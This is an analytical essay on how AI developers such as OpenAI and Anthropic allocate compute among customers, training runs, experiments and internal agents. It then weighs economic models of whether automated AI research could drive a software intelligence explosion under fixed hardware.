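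Anthropic's split moved the other way. In the first half of 2025, serving customers took at most 44 per cent of its compute spending, and free access to Claude took perhaps another 5 per cent. A year later the two together took at most 34 per cent, although revenue had grown 14-fold. The remainder includes use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff, some of which may be unrelated to research. Even so, the comparison shows that a developer can gain customers very quickly without giving them a larger share of its compute budget.

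### Final training runs

Most research and development compute goes to work other than training the released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the share spent on final training runs at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, became available because the two listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their research compute spending.

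The disclosures do not give the cost of individual runs. Denain and Wu estimate it from each model's training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A hypothetical run uses 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and links. Each chip peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At a quarter of that speed, the run needs 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

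GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated cost of OpenAI's final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges (65,000 chips, 120 days and $2) give about $375 million, out of roughly $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs. An error in the estimated number of chips would therefore change OpenAI's percentage considerably.

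MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs depends largely on its Hailuo video models. Excluding them lowers the share to about 12 per cent, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend more of their budget on final runs, since they can copy methods leaders have already tested. MiniMax may fit that pattern, but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

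Final runs also use chips more efficiently than experiments, which lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. The remaining 77 to 90 per cent of spending covers experiments, data generation and unreleased models, so it is an upper limit on spending for experiments. Researchers disagree about what OpenAI's ratio implies for the importance of experiments.

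Cancelling final training runs would free relatively little hardware. It would have given OpenAI about 11 per cent more compute for its other research and development in 2024, and MiniMax about 29 per cent more. Turning away every customer in 2025 would have roughly doubled OpenAI's research and development compute. Serving customers uses many more chips than final training runs do, but customers also help pay for the hardware.

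### What customers cost research and what they pay back

A chip that serves customers earns money, some of which the developer can spend on more chips. Whether research eventually benefits depends on the profit from each chip and how soon the developer can buy more.

After serving costs, partners' fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 2 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 66 cents in the first half of 2026. It earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers.

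Suppose Anthropic had moved chips that rent for $1 million a year from research to serving customers. At those 2026 averages, the chips would have brought in $6.8 million, leaving about $4.5 million after the costs above. That would have been enough to rent about 4.5 times as many chips as research gave up. If two-thirds of the new chips had gone to research and development, research would have gained about three times what it lost.

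This probably overstates the gain. An additional customer may be worth less than the average one, and Anthropic would have to pay salaries out of the same money. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Revenue from customers can contribute little to research. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, slightly less than the $13.23 billion it spent on serving customers (cost of revenue) and on sales and marketing, so in effect investors paid for all the research. Customers may still have helped indirectly, because investors were probably more willing to fund a company whose revenue had grown 3.5-fold in a year.

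The delay before revenue can fund research also reduces the payback from serving customers. Anthropic buys most of its capacity so far ahead that revenue earned today mostly pays for experiments that start in a year or more. A developer that expects a decisive research advance within months has reason to keep its chips in research and accept slower revenue growth.

However, a developer whose research produces no better models eventually loses customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, describes Anthropic's core plan as using AI to improve its own AI, and notes the company's claim that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. He attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that had become less competitive. If he is right, taking too many chips from research can reduce revenue within a few quarters.

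Anthropic had ample money in 2026, with $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised, by thezvi's count. But it had trouble finding chips at short notice, so more revenue that year would not have quickly brought it much more hardware. Revenue matters more for later years. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The amount due in those twelve months is about a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

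Some of the largest contracts require Anthropic to pay for chips whether or not it uses them. If customer demand were lower than expected, the company could use the idle chips for research for as long as it could keep paying.

### The shortage of 2026

Demand from customers rose faster in 2026 than developers had planned for. GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent by May, according to Epoch AI, which considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Prices had previously been falling, from about $3 an hour for a one-year H100 rental in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. A fixed budget rents 23 per cent fewer chip-hours when prices rise by 30 per cent. Developers with long contracts at older prices avoided much of that increase, but research groups that rent for short periods probably did not.

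Anthropic's spending on research, training and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its spending on serving paying and free users grew 2.6-fold. The company could have given more chips to customers, whose demand it could not meet, because it assigns a shared pool to whatever work it considers most productive. This is the clearest first-hand account from a developer in the shortage, and it counts against the idea that customers generally get priority when chips are scarce.

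The shortage raised Anthropic's costs in the third quarter. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion, according to the investor research site Sacra. About half of that spending, $5.0 billion, was for compute that cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and the company returned to an operating loss.

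Anthropic could have avoided some of that cost by using research chips to serve customers. It paid the premium instead, which suggests that it valued the research time more highly. But some of those chips may have been unsuitable for serving customers, or Anthropic may have wanted part of the new capacity for research.

Part of Anthropic's extra capacity came from xAI, which also develops large models. xAI rented out all of Colossus 1, a data centre that held roughly half of the company's compute at the end of 2025. The arrangement has since grown into a series of deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. xAI was expanding its second site at the same time, so its own research may not have shrunk, but it chose rental income over a large amount of compute that it could have used for its models.

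The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai both spent several times as much on research and development compute as on inference in 2025, mainly because they had little revenue ($53 million for MiniMax in three quarters and $27 million for Z.ai in half a year). Their accounts therefore do not show customers crowding out research, even though US export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to the most advanced chips. Chinese companies with large existing businesses could be in a very different position, and both sets of accounts end before demand surged in 2026.

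## How many experiments and AI agents the hardware can run

A leading developer's research chips could finish a few hundred very large experiments in a year, or tens of thousands of smaller ones. Experiment throughput depends on how much arithmetic the chips deliver and how much each experiment needs:

experiments per day = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400 seconds ÷ FLOP per experiment

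### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses 850,000 H100e for experiments, which is close to all of OpenAI's estimated research and development compute at the end of 2025. Each H100e peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Assuming the chips achieve 30 per cent of that peak, they perform about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An experiment 1 per cent of that size needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chips could finish about nine a day. In practice the experiments would run in parallel. If each took ten days, about 87 could run at once, each on nearly 10,000 H100e.

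| Experiment size, relative to Grok 4 | Finished per day | Finished per year | Running at once, at ten days each | H100e per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87 | 32,000 | 870 | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 3,200 | 87 | about 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 320 | about 9 | about 97,000 |

Experiment size matters far more than the uncertainty about chip numbers. The estimate of OpenAI's fleet could be wrong by a little over a quarter in either direction, while the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100. A team that learns to answer a question at 0.1 per cent of frontier scale instead of 10 per cent gains as much throughput as if it had a hundred times as many chips.

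The example overstates how many experiments the developer can run. Experiments get only part of research and development compute, and many of them use 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the peak speed. For pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, Denain and Wu assume that Nvidia's H800 chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed, usually the 16-bit peak. At 15 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the developer could run about two experiments a day instead of nine.

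Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, uses even less of the chips' capacity because the model spends much of the time generating text. Denain and Wu give two ranges for this utilisation, 5 to 20 per cent and 1 to 10 per cent. At 5 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the developer would finish fewer than one of the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP experiments a day.

### Why experiments leave chips idle

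A final training run is a single, carefully prepared job that runs for months, whereas experiments start and stop constantly, often with new code that fails on the first attempt. A large experiment also can't begin until enough closely linked chips are free at once, so some chips may sit idle while others finish. If chips were idle a quarter of the time, the nine experiments a day in the example would fall to between six and seven.

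AI agents may already be reducing these losses. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff find coding agents very good at fixing research infrastructure problems. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. However, the company's compute also grew over that period. A shift towards smaller experiments would also raise the count, and OpenAI does not report experiment size.

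OpenAI's researchers do not seem to lack experiments to run. In August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, then unreleased, for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but a larger allocation to other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Researchers evidently had other work ready for most of those chips, though it may have been less valuable than the work it replaced.

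### What more chips cannot buy

No developer could run one of the 1 per cent experiments in under three hours, the time that simple division gives for all 850,000 H100e working together. Training is a long series of small corrections to a model's weights, and each correction starts from the result of the previous one. Extra chips can share the work within a correction, but eventually each chip has so little to do that it spends most of its time exchanging results with the others. The developer could instead use more data in each correction, but beyond a certain amount the extra data barely improves the correction.

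Reinforcement learning has a further delay. If a model practises on a task that takes an hour to attempt, it can't learn from the attempt until the hour is over. Developers are training agents for longer and longer tasks, so the minimum duration of some experiments is probably rising.

Many experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones. If answering a question takes ten experiments in sequence, at ten days each, the answer takes 100 days however many chips are available. A developer can save some of that time by starting follow-up experiments before it knows which ones it will need. Suppose each result determines which of two follow-ups is needed. Running three steps at once then takes seven experiments (one, plus two, plus four) and ten days, instead of three experiments and thirty days. Six steps would take 63 experiments, which the chips in the example could barely run at once.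 Ten steps would take 1,023, which is too many. The method also works only if researchers can list the possible follow-ups in advance, and they often can't predict the next question.

A larger research effort wastes more work on duplication as well. Two teams may test the same idea without knowing it, or test two ideas that turn out to give the same improvement. Rival companies keep their results secret, so they repeat one another's experiments too. Economists represent such losses with a parallelisation penalty, written λ (lambda). In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the rate of software progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, where effort combines compute and labour:

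rate of progress ∝ (research effort)^λ

Ten times the effort gives ten times the progress if λ is 1, but only 3.2 times the progress if λ is 0.5, in which case a tenfold speedup requires a hundred times the effort. This penalty applies to simultaneous effort, so a developer with a λ below 1 learns more from ten years of steady research than from one year at ten times the scale, if ideas are equally hard to find throughout. The paper assumes only that λ is at most 1 and does not estimate it. A single exponent is also a crude model of experiments that must happen in sequence, because they take a minimum time that no amount of effort can reduce.

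Automated researchers could lose less effort to duplication than people do if they share everything they find. In Anthropic's 800-hour safety project, nine agents worked in parallel and posted their findings to a shared forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. If all nine agents ran throughout, the project took less than four days. The result shows that parallel agents can make fast progress on at least one problem, but it is weak evidence about the size of λ because there was no comparison group of agents that could not share findings.

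### Counting near-frontier experiments

Experiments of a fixed size become cheaper as hardware and methods improve, but researchers may need experiments that grow with the frontier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* therefore counts experiments relative to the size of training runs:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Dividing research compute by training compute gives the number of full-size training runs that the research chips could perform. The factor x is the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs. It is 1,000 if researchers can learn what they need from a test a thousandth of the full size, and 1 if only full-size tests are informative.

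In the worked example, the chips perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for 32 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Setting x to 10, 100 or 1,000 gives 320, 3,200 or 32,000 experiments, the same yearly totals as in the table above. The formula therefore counts a small test as a near-frontier experiment if it is as informative as a full-size one.

Outsiders know the ratio of research to training compute only roughly. The paper uses one-third for every company and year, based on how OpenAI reportedly divided its 2024 spending between "research" and "training" compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of this spending, which would put the ratio near nine. One-third looks too low because OpenAI's "training" category probably included many runs that never led to a release. Nine is too high because the other nine-tenths also paid for data generation,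 and because experiments do less arithmetic per dollar than final runs. Using nine instead of one-third multiplies the number of experiments OpenAI could run in 2024 by 27.

Better algorithms do not change this ratio. If a discovery halved the compute needed to reach any given level of capability, researchers could build a test model as capable as last year's with half the FLOP, and the same chips could run twice as many such tests. But developers usually use such savings to train a more capable model, so the next final run would still take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A test at 1 per cent of that size would still take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the chips would still finish about nine a day. In the formula, the discovery doubles the effective compute of both research and training, so the two doublings cancel out.

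A better way to predict the results of large runs from small ones would instead raise x. If researchers could trust tests a tenth as large as before, they could run ten times as many on the same chips. The paper treats x as constant, which is reasonable only if automated researchers are no better than people at making these predictions.

More hardware lets a lab run more near-frontier experiments only if its research compute grows faster than its training runs. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's research and development compute grew roughly threefold in 2025. If its largest training run grew fivefold that year, the number of near-frontier experiments it could run fell by about 40 per cent. OpenAI does not disclose the size of its runs, so this may not have happened. Nor could this pattern continue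 for long. If the largest run started at a tenth of research and development compute and grew fivefold a year while the total grew threefold, it would need all of that compute within five years.

### Agents as a second user of research chips

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* also gives a formula for the number of research agents that can run at once:

copies = inference compute × efficiency ÷ compute cost per copy

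Efficiency here means the quality of the algorithms, and the paper assumes that better algorithms improve both training and inference. When efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many agents on the same chips, but only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Software progress on fixed hardware therefore leaves fewer of those experiments per agent.

Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company-wide total may be higher, since Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the platform only as the most-used one. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each made one about every 80 seconds on average.

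OpenAI measures agent use in eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The August figure is equivalent to about one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

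Epoch AI found in October 2026 that this spending had recently been doubling roughly every month. According to the software developer Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's daily spending rising from about $50 in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August. That twelvefold increase in under five months is close to Epoch AI's rate. Most of the increase came after late July, and Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more agents.

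Monthly doubling can't last long. If agents used 1 per cent of a developer's chips, they would need all of them within about seven months, or eight if the developer's chip supply kept quadrupling every year. The need for human supervision may limit agents before chips do. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

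### How many chips an agent needs

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many chips its internal agents use, but customers' bills allow a rough estimate. Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, spent $1.3 million running 100 coding agents for a month, or about $13,000 per agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. With more economical settings, each agent would have cost about $3,000. Anthropic's safety project cost about $22.50 per agent-hour, including experiments, compared with about $18 for Steinberger's agents if they ran around the clock.

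An H100 rented at $2.60 an hour costs about $1,900 a month, so $13,000 would rent seven for a month. But the prices customers pay include the developer's margin. If OpenAI earned about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of serving costs, as Anthropic did, each of Steinberger's agents used about $1,900 of computing a month, enough to rent one H100. The economical version would have used about a quarter of an H100.

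If each agent used one H100e, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would take up less than 3 per cent of the compute the company had at the end of 2025. Even with seven H100e each, they would take up about a sixth, and the company had more compute by August 2026. Internal agents therefore probably still used a small part of Anthropic's hardware that summer. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because the compute an agent uses depends on the size of the model and how long the agent waits for tests to finish.

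### Dividing chips between agents and experiments

A developer that adds agents will usually want to run more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that labour and compute limit each other, since an untested idea does not improve a model and research compute is useful only when there are ideas to test. If AI makes researchers more productive, the developer therefore has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion.

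When the number of chips is fixed, however, more agents mean fewer experiments. The table divides the 850,000 H100e from the earlier example between the two, assuming one H100e per agent:

| Share of chips for agents | Agents running | 1% experiments finished per day | Experiment compute per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42,500 | 8.3 | 19 H100e |
| 50% | 425,000 | 4.4 | 1 H100e |
| 95% | 807,500 | 0.4 | 0.05 H100e |

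Splitting the hardware evenly between agents and experiments would support 425,000 agents. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 1.8 million people on a 40-hour week, which is close to the workforce of millions that Chan and colleagues describe. But the developer would finish only about half as many experiments as it could without agents.

Each agent's share of the experiment compute would be a single H100e, which performs about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day at 30 per cent utilisation. In the earlier example of a team comparing two model designs, tests ranged from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. An agent could run five of the smallest tests a day, but one of the largest would take up its share for more than six months. If agents then needed half as much compute to run, the same chips would run 850,000 of them, and each agent would need more than a year to complete one of the largest tests.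 Agents could pool their shares to finish large tests sooner, but most of them would then have no experiment of their own running.

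## Whether more research labour can make up for fixed hardware

A developer that gave half its chips to AI agents would have far more researchers but could finish only half as many experiments. Whether its research sped up would depend on how well extra thinking can replace chip time for experiments. If thinking can replace it without limit, AI that improves its own software could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating with no added hardware. Otherwise, the acceleration ends once the developer can't test its ideas any faster.

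### The bottleneck argument

Sceptics of such an explosion argue from five premises:

1. Progress in AI software needs experiments, because researchers can't reliably work out in advance which ideas will succeed.
2. Experiments need compute.
3. The supply of compute is close to fixed over the months in which an explosion would happen.
4. Past some point, extra research labour can't replace missing experiments.
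5. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last.

If compute is fixed and there is a limit to what labour can add, research has a maximum speed. Agents might bring the developer up to that speed by removing every wasted experiment, but the developer could not sustain it for long. As ideas got harder to find, keeping the same pace would take more and more experiments, and there would be no extra chips to run them on.

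The strongest version of the argument is in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an early 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. They start from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that an explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input to software progress. (A newer model by Tadepalli, which also leaves out experiment compute, produces an explosion in 49 per cent of its simulations.) Erdil and Barnett think research effort is probably not the only input. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They think this suggests that experiments matter, but admit that it does not show whether labour could replace them.

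They also argue that programming libraries and coding tools have already automated much research work without dramatically accelerating science. That evidence is dated because it predates the agents that developers now run by the tens of thousands.

Erdil and Barnett use evidence from manufacturing to judge how strong the bottleneck might be. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US factories was 0.7. Erdil and Barnett write that if AI research were similar, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. More chips would relieve the shortage, but AI could speed up their production only after companies had deployed it throughout the semiconductor supply chain. Erdil and Barnett call their evidence low in quality and accept that AI research could be an exception, but they still consider an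 explosion unlikely by default.

### The production function and its ceiling

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how far a business changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. If labour becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to machines and σ is 0.7, the business will use about 7 per cent more labour per machine. Economists often assume that σ stays the same whatever the mix, which leads to the constant-elasticity production function:

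Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three are relative to today, so Y is 1 when K and L are both 1. The weight on compute is α (alpha). At the starting point, 1 per cent more compute raises the pace by α per cent, and 1 per cent more labour raises it by 1 − α per cent. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way of expressing σ. The inputs are substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1) and complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1). When ρ is zero, σ is 1 and the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function.

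Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows, and ρ is −0.4. The term L^ρ is then 1 divided by L^0.4. It falls to 0.40 when labour has grown tenfold, 0.16 at a hundredfold and 0.01 at 100,000-fold. With unlimited labour the term vanishes, leaving only the compute term:

maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)

If α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4, the maximum is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7 times today's pace. If ρ is −0.2 instead, it is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought used this calculation to restate the sceptics' case before arguing against it. The manufacturing estimate of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4. Whitfill and Wu's paper has nearly the same title as Davidson's.

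The table shows the pace of progress as labour grows, with fixed compute and an α of 0.5:

| Research labour | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.4x | 2.8x | 3.2x |
| 100x | 3.9x | 6.0x | 10x |
| 1,000x | 4.9x | 10x | 32x |
| 100,000x | 5.5x | 20x | 316x |
| unlimited | 5.7x | 32x | no limit |

If AI agents increased a developer's research labour tenfold, its progress would speed up by a factor of between 2.4 and 3.2. The developer would struggle to tell from that result whether the maximum speedup was 5.7 times, 32 times or unlimited. Early speedups from AI are therefore poor evidence of how much progress can eventually accelerate.

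The value of α matters as much as ρ:

| Weight on compute (α) | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20x | 412x |
| 0.5 | 5.7x | 32x |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 5.9x |

Davidson assumes an α of 0.5 throughout. Budgets offer a rough check, because a company that spends efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to that input's effect on output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule and cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If all the rest was compute, α is about 0.67 and the ceilings are 2.8 and 7.6. OpenAI's 2025 accounts suggest a lower α, since 55 per cent of its research and development spending went to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. At 0.55, the ceilings are 4.5 and 20. Both budgets include final training runs and other work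 besides experiments, so the true α could be lower still.

Extra compute also matters more as labour becomes abundant. If α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4, then after a hundredfold increase in labour, another 1 per cent of labour raises the pace of research by only 0.14 per cent, while another 1 per cent of compute raises it by 0.86 per cent. A developer in that position would want to move some chips from running agents to running experiments.

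### When progress becomes explosive

The production function gives the pace of research for a given amount of labour. In an explosion the amount of labour rises too, because better software lets the same chips run more agents. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* describes this loop with an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the rate at which algorithms improve. F is research effort, given by the production function above. λ is the penalty for duplicated effort, and θ (theta) is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect later ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

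Whether progress explodes depends on the total power of A on the right side, counting both A^φ and the agents' contribution to F. If the power is exactly 1, software improves by a constant percentage each year. Below 1, the percentage falls over time. Above 1, it rises without limit, and in the equation A becomes infinite on a finite date. Once AI can do everything human researchers do, the condition for an explosion takes one of three forms (the paper writes γ where this table has α):

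| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Agents can carry research alone, so effort grows in proportion to A |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 | Effort grows only as fast as A^(1−α) |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | Effort reaches a ceiling, so only easier discoveries can speed up progress |

With invented values of 0.4 for φ and 0.8 for λ, the sum is 1.2 if σ is above 1, and progress explodes. If σ is exactly 1, an α of 0.5 means the sum falls to 0.8 and progress slows down, while an α of 0.2 would give 1.04, just enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, φ alone would have to exceed 1 for an explosion. A constant staff of human researchers would then eventually cause one without help from AI, which the paper describes as fairly implausible.

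These conditions describe the long run, and progress can still accelerate for a while when they are not met. In the same example, suppose ρ is −0.4, α is 0.5 and the developer suddenly has unlimited labour. Research effort jumps 5.7-fold, and after the duplication penalty software improves four times as fast as before. But ideas get harder to find, and by the time software is ten times as efficient, its growth rate has fallen back to its original level. Erdil and Barnett do not show how they reached their claim that the explosion would fizzle out within a factor of ten, but these values give about the same answer. With a ρ of −0.2, software at first improves 16 times as fast as before, and returns to the original rate only once it is about 100 times as efficient.

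Cunningham and colleagues use a test that applies to the present instead of the distant future. They ask how much a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raises the productivity of AI research. By their rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself if the figure is at least 15 per cent. They estimate a figure of about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared and think it has been rising. A shortage of experiment compute would lower it again as research labour grew, and faster if σ is low. Because the calibration is rough, the gap between 9 and 15 per cent is weak evidence that the threshold is still some way off.

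### Are estimates from manufacturing any guide?

Davidson accepts that hardware is fixed and that ideas get harder to find, but he disputes the other premises and has several objections to the claim that labour can't replace compute. The published estimates of ρ he cites range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at about 2 to 100 times today's pace. But these estimates mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Automated research could raise that ratio by a factor of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

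Estimates over longer periods also tend to give values of ρ closer to zero. Davidson's explanation, which he takes from the economist Chad Jones, is that businesses that suddenly gain workers can't use them well at first, but over time they invent production methods that suit the new mix of labour and capital. That took factories years or decades, but fast-thinking agents might reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

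A sceptic can reply that businesses built new equipment while they reorganised, and a developer with fixed hardware can't add any. The developer would also have to find out which new research methods work, which may require experiments. If the formula is unreliable far outside the data, the true ceiling could as easily be below the formula's estimate as above it.

Davidson notes that unlimited agents could in principle replace compute completely by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though he does not expect this to be feasible. On fixed hardware, it would also take vastly more chip time than running the experiment directly, because a large model performs billions of operations to write a single word.

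Davidson's more direct argument is that the ceilings implied by manufacturing are implausibly low. He argues that trillions of maximally capable researchers using today's chips could choose better ideas, design each test more carefully, stop failing runs early, learn more from small models and speed up every layer of the software. A washing machine factory would gain much less from comparable improvements. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

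That conclusion depends on Davidson's choice of α. A ceiling of 30 implies a ρ of −0.2 if α is 0.5, but −0.35 if α is 0.3. Someone who shares his intuition about the ceiling could therefore still believe that labour and compute are almost as hard to substitute for each other in AI research as in manufacturing. A sceptic could also reject the intuition and accept a low ceiling, which Davidson considers a viable position.

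### Smarter researchers

Studies of manufacturing measure what happens when a business has more workers, not when all its workers become more capable or think faster, which is a large part of what AI could offer. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. The median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. If that is right, a ceiling of 5.7 is already too low, since AI could presumably improve on the best human researchers. But eight guesses are weak evidence for such a large effect.

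Tadepalli also argues that having more researchers is different from having more skilled ones. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. The example supports Davidson's view that ability matters. It also means that a developer can't make up for mediocre agents by running more of them, so counts of agents may overstate the research labour available.

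Sceptics reply that the ceiling holds for any amount of labour, however skilled. Better researchers raise it only if they learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as adding compute. If careful design tripled what researchers learned from each experiment, a ceiling of 5.7 would rise to about 17. Sceptics accept that such gains exist but expect them to run out, because an experiment can yield only so much information, however well it is designed. Neither side has good evidence about how much the best possible design would add.

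### Experiments that get cheaper

Davidson's strongest objection is that researchers need experiments, and they can run more of them on fixed compute as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests of a given capability.

If this is the right way to count experiments, the bottleneck argument fails even when σ is below 1. The numbers of agents and experiments then both grow in proportion to A. Because the production function has constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles the output), research effort also grows in proportion to A. The condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1, the same as when labour and compute are easy substitutes.

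Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, which will not need less compute as long as developers use better algorithms to train more capable models instead of smaller ones. Fixed hardware can then run only the same number of near-frontier experiments even as the number of agents grows, so hardware again limits research.

Davidson doubts that researchers need these experiments, because they might learn enough from tests that use an ever smaller fraction of the developer's compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. However, OpenAI had largely settled on the design before making those predictions. Research depends on judging which of many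 untested ideas will still help at full size, and that is probably harder to predict from small models.

Davidson also argues from history. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell substantially. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

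This is good evidence against an extreme bottleneck, but a sceptic could explain it in several ways. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that research staff at leading developers also grew two- to threefold a year, and the extra people may have compensated for the lost experiments. The world total may also be the wrong measure. A developer that increases spending on both its final run and its research tenfold can still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, even while the rest of the world falls behind.

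Eth and Davidson themselves raise a more serious problem, which is that each increase in hardware may have opened up easy discoveries that were impossible at a smaller scale. If so, growth in hardware sustained part of the past decade's software progress, and that part would end once the supply of chips stopped growing.

They express the difficulty of finding new ideas as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion needs a value above 1, which is equivalent to φ + λ > 1. They estimated a value between about 1 and 4 from past progress, then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. The low end applies if progress needs large experiments. An explosion looks likely over most of the original range, but the lower range leaves the outcome open.

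### Routes that need little compute

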